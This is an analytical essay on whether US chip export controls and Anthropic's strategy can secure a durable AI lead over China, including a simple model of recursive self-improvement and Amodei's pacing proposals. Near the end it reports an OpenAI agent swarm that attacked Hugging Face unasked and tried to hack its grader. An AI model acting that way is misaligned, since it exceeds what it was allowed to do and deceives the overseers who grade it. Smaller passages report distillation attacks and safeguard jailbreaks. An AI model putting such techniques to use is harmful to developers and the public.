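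Most Chinese companies publish their best models, so open weights mainly help them catch up with one another, and also help US companies. Spies could steal a closed model's weights or the methods behind it. Anthropic adds that Chinese companies use US models as tools for their own AI research, so they get part of the benefit of AI-led research in the US as soon as a model goes on sale.

Anthropic worries most about distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accuses three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

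| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, use of software tools |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, coding, use of tools and computers |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers |

The companies reached Claude through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with ordinary ones. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out step by step the reasoning behind a finished answer, which is good material for training a reasoning model. It also had Claude grade answers so that DeepSeek could use the grades as rewards in its own training. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

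Anthropic identified the companies from IP addresses, the infrastructure they used and the technical details attached to each request. Some of these details matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic says in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms.

The disclosure comes from Anthropic, which competes with all three companies. Anthropic didn't publish the underlying records, so outsiders can't check who was behind the accounts. Tom's Hardware notes that several leading Chinese companies dispute that their progress comes from distillation.

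A harder problem is that the disclosure counts exchanges but doesn't measure what the companies gained from them. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to make its small distilled models in January 2025, so several million exchanges are enough to matter. But DeepSeek accounted for only 150,000 exchanges, under 1% of the total, and these are unlikely to explain much of its success. Anthropic claims only that Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on US models, which may well be true of MiniMax and much less true of DeepSeek.

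Kimi K3 provides some indirect evidence. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that this would explain why K3 was so much weaker at hacking than at ordinary coding, because Anthropic blocks Claude from answering advanced hacking questions and Moonshot would have had no such answers to train on. But Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was closer to the US models on hacking than it was overall, so at least one Chinese company learned these skills some other way. Anthropic's disclosure doesn't name Z.ai, and perhaps Moonshot did rely more on Claude.

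Distillation also complicates the case for chip controls. Anthropic concedes that it undermines them, because a follower can acquire abilities without the chips needed to develop them independently. But Anthropic also argues that distillation makes the controls more necessary, because distilling on a large scale takes advanced chips too. Both claims can be true, but distillation still gives a company with few chips most of what a company with many chips discovered. That makes a lead in chips less valuable, and chip controls alone won't solve the problem.

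US companies can make distillation harder. Many now hide their models' reasoning, which is reportedly a problem for DeepSeek, and Anthropic strengthened its defences again in October. US companies can also wait longer before releasing their best models. ChinaTalk argues that if followers owe six months of progress to learning from US models, and US companies hold back new models for an extra six months, the followers lose about six months of new material to learn from.

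### How a lead could feed on itself

Anthropic's argument for a durable lead starts with experiments. Researchers have to test ideas for better training methods, usually on small models first, and most ideas fail. A company with five times as many chips can test roughly five times as many ideas, or test the promising ones at a more realistic scale.

Amodei writes that every leading company regularly finds improvements that make training about 1.2 times as efficient, sometimes finds one that doubles efficiency, and very occasionally finds one that increases it tenfold. These gains multiply, so four of the small ones slightly more than double efficiency (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07). The company can then train a better model on the same chips.

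Up to this point the process is ordinary research, and people set its pace. It becomes a loop once the better model does the research itself. A company can run thousands of copies of a model that writes the code for experiments and interprets the results. If these copies find improvements faster than people did, the next model arrives sooner and is even better at finding improvements.

A slower loop also works through revenue. The company with the best model attracts more customers, and their payments buy more chips. According to 80,000 Hours, China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn. In the optimistic scenario of Anthropic's 2028 paper, allies and scientists also gravitate to the country that is ahead. These effects don't require AI to do research, so they could preserve a US lead even if the faster loop never starts. But they are the usual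 advantages of a market leader, and market leaders sometimes lose their position despite them.

### A simple model of the loop

The following model is an illustration and doesn't forecast anything. Economists use similar equations for research in general. Let *A* be the level of a company's software, meaning how much useful work it gets from each chip, and let *C* be its number of chips. If AI does all the research, the research effort is *C* × *A*, and the software improves at the rate

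dA/dt = c·(C·A)^λ · A^(1−β)

The constant *c* only sets the units. λ is how much extra effort helps. It is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work, so that doubling the effort less than doubles the speed. β is how quickly new improvements get harder to find. The result depends mostly on the ratio

r = λ/β

which is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of research effort, if effort grows steadily. In the loop, every doubling of software also doubles the effort. If r is 1, each doubling of software takes as long as the last. If r is below 1, each takes longer than the one before and progress slows down, unless the company buys more chips. If r is above 1, each takes less time and progress accelerates.

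Now suppose that a rival starts with the same software but has *k* times fewer chips, that neither side adds any, and that nobody copies. If r is below 1, the rival's software eventually settles at a level lower than the leader's by a fixed factor of

k^(r/(1−r))

The table shows how sensitive this is to r. In the table, 11 is the advantage Anthropic expects from tighter controls, and 5 is close to the present advantage.

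| r | Final software gap if k = 5 | Final software gap if k = 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 times | 2.8 times |
| 0.5 | 5 times | 11 times |
| 0.7 | 43 times | about 270 times |
| 1 or more | No limit | No limit |

The rival also has fewer chips to run its worse software on. With k = 11 and r = 0.5, its total research capacity ends up 1/121 of the leader's (11 × 11 = 121).

The rival's lag in months grows steadily, whatever the value of r. The rival goes through the same stages as the leader but k^λ times more slowly. If λ is 0.5 and k is 11, that is 3.3 times more slowly, so after two years the rival has reached the level the leader reached after about seven months. The lead in months is therefore durable even if r is 1 or lower, as long as the rival has to discover everything for itself.

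The real gap in months has stayed roughly level since January 2025, so that condition plainly doesn't hold. Suppose instead that a follower copies well enough to stay exactly *m* months behind, and that the leader's ability doubles every *d* months. The follower is then behind by a factor of

2^(m/d)

If ability doubles every four months, a follower four months behind has half the leader's ability. Today's lead of six or seven months would make the leader about 3 times as capable as the follower. Anthropic's goal is a longer lead, which would make the leader 8 times as capable at 12 months and 64 times at 24 months.

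When followers can copy the leader's models, the lead no longer grows on its own. But if the leader speeds up, a lag of the same number of months becomes a larger gap in ability. If ability doubled every two months instead of four, the leader would be 9.5 times as capable as a follower six and a half months behind. Mowshowitz makes this point about Kimi K3, writing that the lag is now fewer months than before "but the months are denser now". A follower might also find it harder to stay only six months behind a faster leader, because collecting a model's answers and training on them takes time, and the model could be out of date by the time the follower had finished copying it.

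The model leaves out at least two limits that would make a lead smaller. In the model, better software can fully replace chips, and software can improve forever. In reality, a large experiment needs chips however clever the researcher is, and software can only get so much out of any chip. A leader with r above 1 would pull ahead quickly and then slow down as it approached that second limit, and the follower would eventually reach it too. The lead in software would therefore end even in the most explosive case, but it could have lasting effects if the leader used it to do something the follower couldn't undo.

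### Whether AI already speeds up AI research

Nobody knows the value of r. In 2025, Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, considered values from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of about 1.2. That range covers almost every outcome, since at 0.4 a fivefold advantage in chips leads to software only about three times better, while at 1 or above the gap grows without limit. The range is hard to narrow because the estimates have to come from years when the number of researchers and the supply of chips were growing together, which makes their effects difficult to separate.

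The model also assumes that AI does all the research, which it doesn't yet. According to an index Anthropic published in September 2026, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so they may overstate Claude's share.

Even if the 26% figure is right, the effect on speed could be modest. If Claude did that share of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the work would take 74% as long, so research would go about 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace this way, AI would have to do half the work instantly. This estimate is rough because Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead, and supervising it takes time.

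Anthropic's reports about its own pace fit this arithmetic. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model's abilities and risks, the company reported no sustained doubling of the pace of progress. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues similarly found that the feedback from AI to AI research was not yet strong enough to sustain itself, meaning that each round of improvement still led to less than one further round of the same size.

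This evidence is about 2026, and the inputs are changing quickly. A share that went from under 1% to 26% in six months could pass half within another year. But the last parts of the work, such as deciding which questions are worth a month of a large cluster's time, may be the hardest to hand over to AI. If so, people will still limit the pace long after AI does most of the work.

If a US model could carry out AI research alone in late 2027, Chinese companies seven months behind would have such a model in mid-2028 and could use it to build better models on whatever chips they had. The US would gain a lasting advantage only if its companies pulled so far ahead in those seven months that Chinese companies could no longer catch up by copying them.

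### What a durable lead would require

Amodei's argument starts from a US lead in models and a larger supply of chips, and the US has both. The chip advantage is less secure than the lead in models, because it depends on export controls that Washington has loosened before.

Preventing copying is the condition that the US is furthest from meeting. ChinaTalk estimates that the US lead would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese companies didn't closely follow US ones, which is just above the bottom of Anthropic's range of 12 to 24 months. To reach even 12 months at the present ratio of US to Chinese chips, the US would have to shut off nearly all the ways Chinese companies learn from US ones, including legal ones such as reading papers. That isn't realistic, so a lead of that length would also require a much larger advantage in chips, or US companies keeping their best models private. If Anthropic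 did so, it would lose some of the revenue it uses to pay for chips.

AI-led research would also have to produce advances faster than followers can copy them, and so far it hasn't. This could change in a year or two, and Forethought's middle value for r suggests that it is a serious possibility once AI can do nearly all the work. But US companies would have to let AI keep building better AI, and Amodei now wants the law to limit how fast they may do so. Such a limit might shrink the US lead less than it seems to, since followers would have less to copy, but it would slow the process that his 2025 essay relied on to make the lead last.

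The evidence from 2026 better supports a temporary lead of six to eight months than a durable one. Stricter controls and better defences against copying might stretch that lead to a year. Amodei's original claim that there is "at least the possibility" of a durable advantage is therefore about right. Anthropic's 2028 paper states as fact that an advantage in compute "compounds" into a durable lead, but this hadn't yet happened.

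## Whether a lead for the US and its allies is better than parity

Amodei's last premise is that a unipolar world would be better than one in which China also has powerful AI. This combines three claims: that Chinese leadership in AI would be bad, that parity between the two countries would be bad, and that a lead for the US and its allies would be good. Someone could accept the first claim and reject the others because they prefer two equal powers that can restrain each other to one power that nobody can restrain. Amodei rejects parity because he thinks it would turn into a Chinese lead.

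### Why Anthropic fears a Chinese lead

Anthropic's first reason for preferring a lead is the risk of repression. In its *2028* paper, Anthropic argues that authoritarian governments have always needed people to monitor and punish their populations, and that powerful AI may remove this limit. Chinese security agencies already use facial recognition, biometric data and communications surveillance in Xinjiang on a scale that human officers could not manage alone, and China exports such technology to other autocratic governments.

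The other reason is military. The Chinese army is buying commercial AI systems, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Anthropic adds that if a Chinese company had built a model like Claude Mythos Preview before anyone else had one, the Communist Party could have used it to break into American infrastructure.

Jeffrey Ding agrees that AI surveillance is worrying, but he argues in ChinAI that it is a big leap to conclude that repression will take hold around the world if China keeps pace in AI. He quotes two scholars of internet governance, Christopher Yoo and Alex Mueller, who compare such fears to the old American belief that the internet would spread democracy. The internet did not free China, Russia or Iran, and Yoo and Mueller doubt that Chinese technology will make governments repressive if they weren't already. This is a fair objection to Anthropic's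 claim about exports, but it doesn't address the claim about people in China.

For people in China, a US lead would mostly delay their government's use of stronger AI for repression. In the better of Anthropic's two scenarios, China matches the best 2028 US models in 2029 or 2030. The surveillance in Xinjiang began with much weaker AI than anything on sale in 2026, so a government a year or two behind can still automate a great deal of repression. A US lead would mainly benefit people outside China, who would have less to fear from China's army and hackers.

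### Whether parity would turn into a Chinese lead

Amodei expects China to put more talent, money and attention into military AI than the US. He argues that this, combined with China's large industrial base, could take China from parity to "a commanding lead on the global stage", in other areas as well as AI.

Ding thinks Amodei has misjudged China, which Ding considers slow to adopt new technology. China has strong cloud-computing companies such as Alibaba, but Chinese businesses are half as likely as US businesses to use cloud computing. The US military is probably the best in the world at getting private companies to help it adopt the cloud. In a paper due to appear in *Security Studies*, Ding finds that China is well behind the US in efficiently using the same technologies, facilities and staff for both military and industrial purposes, despite Beijing's official policy of "military-civil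 fusion".

This evidence counts against Amodei's point about talent and attention but is less relevant to his point about industry. If cheap drones decide future wars, the country that can build more of them has an advantage, even if few of its offices use cloud computing.

Ding makes a broader historical argument in his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, which covers more than ten general-purpose technologies that all spread slowly. If AI is similar, parity in 2028 would not be very dangerous, because neither army could do much with its models for years. But a US lead in 2028 would not be worth much either, so the argument weakens Amodei's case for fearing parity about as much as his case for hoping for a lead.

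AI may still spread faster than earlier technologies did, as one of Ding's readers objected. Anthropic bases its claim that a government could field new military capabilities within weeks on a discussion of the war in Ukraine, where armies have cut the time to develop and test new weapons to weeks. Ding answers that there has been a lot of hype about AI in drones.

Hacking supports Anthropic's case better. An army has to buy drones, train people to use them and rewrite its plans, whereas a hacking unit can try a new model the day it arrives. Defenders can work quickly too, as Firefox's developers did with Mythos Preview, and Ding is not convinced that AI will help attackers more than defenders. So parity could start to matter within months in cyberattacks but take many years to matter in logistics.

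Anthropic partly agrees with Ding, warning in its paper that China could make up for slightly weaker models by adopting them faster. In its bad scenario for 2028, Chinese models are only "a few months behind" US ones. This is close to the lag of six to eight months in late 2026, so the scenario is roughly the present gap with much more powerful models on both sides. Whether this gap would favour China depends on which country adopts AI faster, and Ding's evidence suggests the US would.

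### Outcomes between the two scenarios

Ding also objects that Anthropic offers only two futures, one in which democracies lead and one in which authoritarian AI wins. He compares this to the false choices of religious fanatics. He says he would sketch several scenarios he considers more likely if he had unlimited time, but he doesn't describe any.

A world could be bipolar by Amodei's definition and still leave the US with a large advantage. This would happen if China had models as good as the best US ones but a fifth of the chips. In June 2026 Amodei imagined a country of 100 million AI geniuses, with 10 million each working on military strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research and intelligence. With its share of the chips, China could run about 20 million copies of the same quality, enough to match the US in two of these fields if it gave up all the others.

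The two countries' AI industries may also stay entangled. The US start-up Perplexity lets its subscribers use Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and used to offer a version of DeepSeek's R1 with the censorship removed. Ding thinks it is fanciful to imagine an all-American system competing with an all-Chinese one.

Amodei's picture of a decisive lead is also extreme. He compares a country with powerful AI facing one three years behind to Second World War Marines facing medieval swordsmen. But in early 2025 he thought the US could get at most two years ahead. A shorter lead might still win a war, though nobody knows how much shorter it could be.

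### Whether China would sabotage a US lead

In Amodei's argument, China either gets enough chips or falls behind. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), published five weeks after Amodei's essay, explains why China might also attack. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI.

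"Superintelligence Strategy" considers a state that is close to dominating AI, for example because its systems have begun to improve themselves without human help. If that state keeps control of its AI, it may soon be able to defeat its rivals, perhaps even by disabling their nuclear weapons. If it loses control, the AI may endanger everyone. Its rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project even if they don't know which would happen. They could begin with spying and hidden sabotage of training runs, then openly launch cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and as a last resort bomb the data centres.

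Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this situation "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They think it could keep the peace, because a state that expects sabotage has less reason to try for dominance. They object to a race for a monopoly, but not to export controls as such. They want governments to keep track of advanced chips, mainly to keep them from terrorists and rogue states.

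Anthropic expects a large lead to have the opposite effect. In its good scenario, the "overwhelming AI advantage" of the US deters aggression. Both predictions could come true at different times. Once a country has an overwhelming advantage, attacking it may be hopeless, but before that, its rivals can see the advantage coming and can still prevent it. Chip controls could also give China less reason to avoid attacking Taiwan. Most advanced chips come from there, and if China can't buy them, it has less to lose than the US if a war or blockade stops production.

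Critics have mostly doubted that the threat of sabotage would keep the peace. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence, because a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, while a country relying on sabotage would have to attack first, based on a guess about what its rival's AI will soon be able to do.

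Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states would find it very hard to judge whether a rival was making a bid for dominance. They can count data centres in satellite photographs, but they can't see better algorithms that way. A state could therefore miss a real bid or attack a rival that isn't making one. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja defended deterrence in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025).

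If Arnold is right, deterrence is unreliable, but that shouldn't reassure anyone planning for a unipolar world, because China might attack by mistake. Parity carries some of the same risk, since either power may fear that the other is about to pull ahead. The danger is probably small while the US lead is six to eight months, which few people would mistake for dominance. The danger would grow if AI started to do AI research alone, which is also when Amodei hopes a temporary lead might become durable.

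### Tegmark's objection to the race

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei first proposed that a coalition of democracies, which he called an "entente", gain a lead in powerful AI. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, replied within days in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). He called the plan a "suicide race" because he thinks companies will learn to build AI smarter than humans before they learn to control it. If so, the country that finishes first will lose along with everyone else, unlike the winner of an arms race. Tegmark wanted the US and China each to adopt binding safety standards and to build only AI tools that people can control.

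Suppose the first country to build powerful AI has a 30% chance of losing control of it, whichever country it is. Amodei's reasons for preferring a US lead still apply in the other 70% of cases, so a unipolar world is still better than a bipolar one if it was better without that risk. If the chance is 100%, there is no difference between the two. Any risk above zero is a reason to prefer a third outcome, in which neither country builds such AI until somebody knows how to control it. Tegmark's objection therefore applies mainly to Amodei's assumption that somebody will build it soon regardless.

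In June 2026 Amodei wrote that serious risks from AI acting on its own might not be far off, and that the most powerful systems could come to resemble nuclear material more than cars or aircraft. He disagrees with Tegmark about whether careful developers can manage these risks, and he expects a lead for the US and its allies to give those developers time to try.

### Whether a US lead is a democratic lead

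Anthropic's *2028* paper usually calls the American side "democracies", as if a US lead were automatically a democratic one. Amodei is less confident in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, which The Decoder describes in *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*. He wants democracies to use AI for defence in all ways "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries", and he lists four possible tools of repression: swarms of autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, personalised propaganda that continues for years, and AI advisers on strategy. The Decoder reports that he worries about the weapons and the advisers mainly because too few people would have their "fingers on the button".

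In his June 2026 essay, Amodei argues that soldiers in a democracy may refuse an unlawful order, but an automated drone army might obey it. Anthropic has the same fear about China, where the government might no longer need human enforcers, and the mechanism doesn't depend on the country. Amodei thinks such a seizure of power could happen quickly or in secret. He is also wary of companies, citing the East India Company, and worries that AI "cannot safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies".

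Amodei proposes several safeguards. Courts or a legal panel could have an off switch for autonomous weapons, and Congress could ban their use inside the US. The government could no longer buy personal data in bulk for surveillance. Anyone facing legal action by the government would have a right to AI as capable as the government's own. Amodei also wants every member of his coalition of democracies to have similar safeguards. The US is supposed to lead that coalition, but it would not yet meet this standard, since he is still asking it to adopt the safeguards.

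### The dispute with the Pentagon

These worries led to a public conflict in February 2026. The Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) insisted on contracts that allowed "any lawful use" of AI models. Anthropic already did a lot of military work and says it was the first frontier company to put its models on the government's classified networks. But its contracts had never covered mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and Amodei refused to add those uses in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026).

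He had different reasons for the two refusals. He considers mass surveillance of Americans incompatible with democracy. He might accept autonomous weapons one day, since he thinks they may become critical for defence, but he said current models were too unreliable and offered to help improve them.

The department threatened to declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and to use the Defense Production Act to force it to remove its limits. Amodei pointed out that the first threat treated Claude as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential.

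Common Dreams reported that Sean Parnell, a Pentagon spokesman, denied that the department wanted to carry out mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", or to develop weapons that operate without human involvement. Amodei was concerned that some of this surveillance is legal. The government can buy detailed records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a full picture of anyone's life. A contract that permits any lawful use would allow this, whatever the department intended at the time.

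Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and in March the department declared the company a supply chain risk under two laws. Anthropic challenged both designations. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that in August a California court ruled that one was unlawful and that the government was retaliating against Anthropic for speaking publicly. In September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other by two votes to one.

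According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the appeals court asked only whether the department's decision was reasonable. The majority accepted the department's fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation and that people might die as a result. The dissenting judge thought the law required malicious intent, which neither court had found.

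Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On 18 November, the administration urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). But Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing, because the same court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

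The department can also argue from democracy, since voters can remove a president but not the head of Anthropic, and it would be strange for a private company to decide how an elected government may defend the country. Amodei accepts that military decisions belong to the department and that it is free to choose another supplier. But the government went much further when it tried to stop its contractors from using Claude on government work. If it can do this to a company that refuses to help with surveillance, other companies have a strong reason to comply.

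Still, Anthropic could publish its refusal, sue the government and win one of its two cases. A Chinese company could hardly expect to do the same against the Chinese army. This is a good reason to trust the US more than China with powerful AI, provided the courts and companies can keep resisting the government.

### The export controls on Anthropic's own models

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic, barring all foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even if they lived in the US or worked for the company. Anthropic said it had no choice but to switch both models off for everyone (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

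Anthropic and the government disagree about the reason for the order. Anthropic wrote in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the order contained no details and that officials had given only verbal evidence of a way around Fable's safeguards. It said the technique was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix its flaws, which other public models could also do. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness". Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, later said that Anthropic had refused to withdraw a model whose safeguards no longer held, and that the government imposed the controls within two hours.

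The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after allowing some "trusted" US organisations to use Mythos 5, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. In return, Anthropic agreed to work with the government on releasing future models and to report malicious activity, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

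The episode was a bad sign for US allies. Amodei's unipolar world includes them, but Britain lost access to Anthropic's best models as completely as China would have. An ally in this position has powerful AI only as long as Washington allows it. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, found it absurd that the same government wanted to sell advanced chips to China.

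The order was also a warning to US companies. Stan (2026) reports in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* that Michael in October called export controls an appropriate way to deal with companies that don't cooperate. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by describing its product as a weapon. His view has some merit, since Anthropic has spent nearly two years telling the government that AI is a matter of national security and that export controls are the right tool. Anthropic does want officials to be able to block unsafe models, but under a law with clear and fair procedures, which the June order lacked.

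### A lead in the hands of a lawless government

Suppose in 2029 the US has powerful AI and China is two years behind. The president ignores Congress and the courts, uses AI to find political opponents in purchased data, and has drones that will obey any order.

Amodei's first four premises still hold, because they concern chips and who can get them. The fifth also holds, but the possibility of a durable lead is now alarming, since no foreign rival could restrain this government and its own citizens might never regain the power to remove it.

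The sixth premise fails. China would still be authoritarian, and parity might still turn into a Chinese lead, but Amodei preferred a US lead because democracies would hold it. Without that reason, the choice is between one unchecked government with powerful AI and two. Two such governments might go to war, and both would oppress their own people. But each could limit the other's power abroad, and smaller countries could seek help from one against the other. Parity may then be less bad for most of the world.

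Even a lawless US government would arguably be more likely than the Communist Party to give way to a democratic one, because Americans have long experience of elections and independent courts. But that experience would not help if powerful AI made repression permanent, as Amodei fears it could.

The US of 2026 is not the country in this example, but supporters of the controls can't know now who will govern the US when powerful AI arrives, or how long the lead will last after that. Anyone unsure about future US governments should prefer a lead that ends after a year or two, as Amodei described to ChinaTalk, over the "long-lasting" lead in his essay.

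The safeguards he proposes at home are therefore part of the case for a US lead, and the case depends on them more the longer the lead lasts. Anthropic's requests on chips aren't conditional on these safeguards, so Congress could pass every export control Anthropic has asked for without adopting any of them.

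## Whether a lead gives developers time to be careful

Anthropic gives a second reason for wanting a lead, besides keeping powerful AI out of the Chinese government's hands. A developer far enough ahead can slow down, test its models properly and fix their problems without being overtaken. Amodei mentioned this to ChinaTalk in early 2025, when he suggested spending about six months of a two-year lead on safety, but it became central to his argument only in the autumn of 2026.

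### From breathing room to pacing

In its May 2026 paper, Anthropic warned that if Chinese companies are level with US ones or just behind them, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release models before taking sensible precautions. It added that governments may also hesitate to regulate, for fear of falling behind. In the paper's good scenario, a lead of 12 to 24 months gives democracies "critical breathing room". Anthropic wants this time for setting rules and norms, though, and does not promise that US companies would use it to slow down.

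In September, Amodei called for slower AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. One reason was that AI had been speeding up AI research since the summer. Another was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and other targets without being asked to, and had tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. He thought that even "an extra year or two" before models became that capable would greatly reduce the danger, if developers used the time to work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend).

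Amodei wanted companies in democracies to agree on limits to the pace of progress, but how much they can slow down depends on the US lead. Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that he acknowledged this constraint. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* describes his condition that a slowdown must not let China overtake the US and its allies. According to the Greek technology site Infocom, Amodei argued in the second part of the essay, on 30 November, that stricter chip export controls would help the US keep its lead and so give companies room to develop their models more carefully.

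### The November proposals

Amodei wants Congress to pass a law with five elements, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* gives the details:

- Companies would assess the risks of a new frontier model when they start to train it or use it internally, as well as before they release it. They would also report serious incidents.
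- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, national security and loss of control. Officials could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk, even if the company only used it internally.
- Independent evaluators would work inside each company, with roughly the access of an employee.
- A company would wait 60 to 90 days before it used a much more capable model to improve future ones. An agency could lengthen the wait, and safety work would be exempt.
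- Officials could stop a company from training or deploying a model above a certain level of capability if its safeguards had not improved to match. Amodei leaves the levels to an agency.

Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, because it gives people time to study a new model before that model helps build the next. He thinks no company should let AI build its own successor without human involvement.

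Anthropic itself also delayed the start of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January 2027. Smaller research projects continued, as Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) explains. Anthropic may delay the start again if its safety and security work isn't ready. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. The company also planned to try a 14-day version of the waiting period after training any model that advances the frontier. It had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. Amodei presents these steps as experiments and doesn't promise to continue them.

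### How many waits a lead covers

The simplest way to compare a lead with these delays is to assume that the leading country makes no progress during them. Dividing the lead by the length of one delay then gives the number of delays the country can go through before its rival catches up.

| US lead | Complete 90-day waits | Complete 60-day waits |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1 | 2 |
| 7 months, about the lead in late 2026 | 2 | 3 |
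| 12 months | 4 | 6 |
| 24 months | 8 | 12 |

By this estimate, a four-month lead would last one or two generations of models, and a lead of 12 to 24 months would last 4 to 12 generations.

Progress would not stop, however, because researchers could keep working with the older models. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, used a computer model to estimate the effect in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). Lifland estimates that a 60–90 day wait would delay AI that can fully automate AI research by about 2 months. It would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months, because the waits between successive models add up. These are the middle values of wide ranges, and they generously assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

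| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90 day wait | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

With a seven-month lead, the US could go through the waiting period and still be ahead. If China didn't slow down at all, that lead would shrink to between 2 and 3.5 months by the time AI could do most office work, and a four-month lead might disappear.

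Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although he thinks his model slightly understates the effect. Amodei, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), calls the same delay "very substantial" because US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both can be right, since research towards dangerous capabilities continued during the delay, while customers may prefer a competitor's model during the six weeks before Anthropic releases its own.

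None of these measures comes close to the extra year or two that Amodei wanted in September. If Chinese companies did not slow down, a slowdown that long would use up a seven-month lead and put China 5 to 17 months ahead. Even the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic hopes for would barely cover it.

### Followers who slow down with the leader

If US companies slowed down, Chinese companies would probably slow down too, since they learn so much from US ones. If a follower stays exactly seven months behind by copying, the leader will still be seven months ahead however often it pauses. On a more cautious assumption, that the follower loses half a month of progress for every month the leader gives up, a five-month US slowdown would reduce a seven-month lead to four and a half months.

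ChinaTalk concluded that a slowdown is more compatible with a US lead than many people think, and that the US could regulate without waiting for an agreement with China. It said that limits on what goes into AI research, such as the number of chips or the use of AI to automate the work, would shrink the US lead but probably not eliminate it. It also said that waiting longer to release finished models to the public would probably preserve the true gap between the two countries and might widen it.

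ChinaTalk also argues that US companies could give up a large share of their computing power and lose less ground than one might expect, because each step up in capability takes several times as much computing power as the last. That is true, but if training becomes four times cheaper each year, as Amodei guesses, a company that gave up half its chips would fall back about six months, which is most of the present lead.

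Amodei's waiting period restricts what a company does with its own new model but doesn't stop the company from selling it. If Anthropic released a model before its wait was over, a Chinese company could use that model for AI research while Anthropic could not. A rule against releasing a model until the wait ends would prevent this, but the company would lose two or three months of sales.

A careful leader also has to consider what followers will do when they catch up. According to Anthropic's May paper, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese AI companies had published any safety test results as of 2025. The US testing office CAISI found that a version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when a tester used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for similar US models. If a company like DeepSeek matches the leader seven months later and publishes its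 model's parameters, the leader's safeguards won't protect anyone from that model. The seven months help only if people use them to prepare, for instance by fixing software that the new model could attack.

### Rivals in the same country

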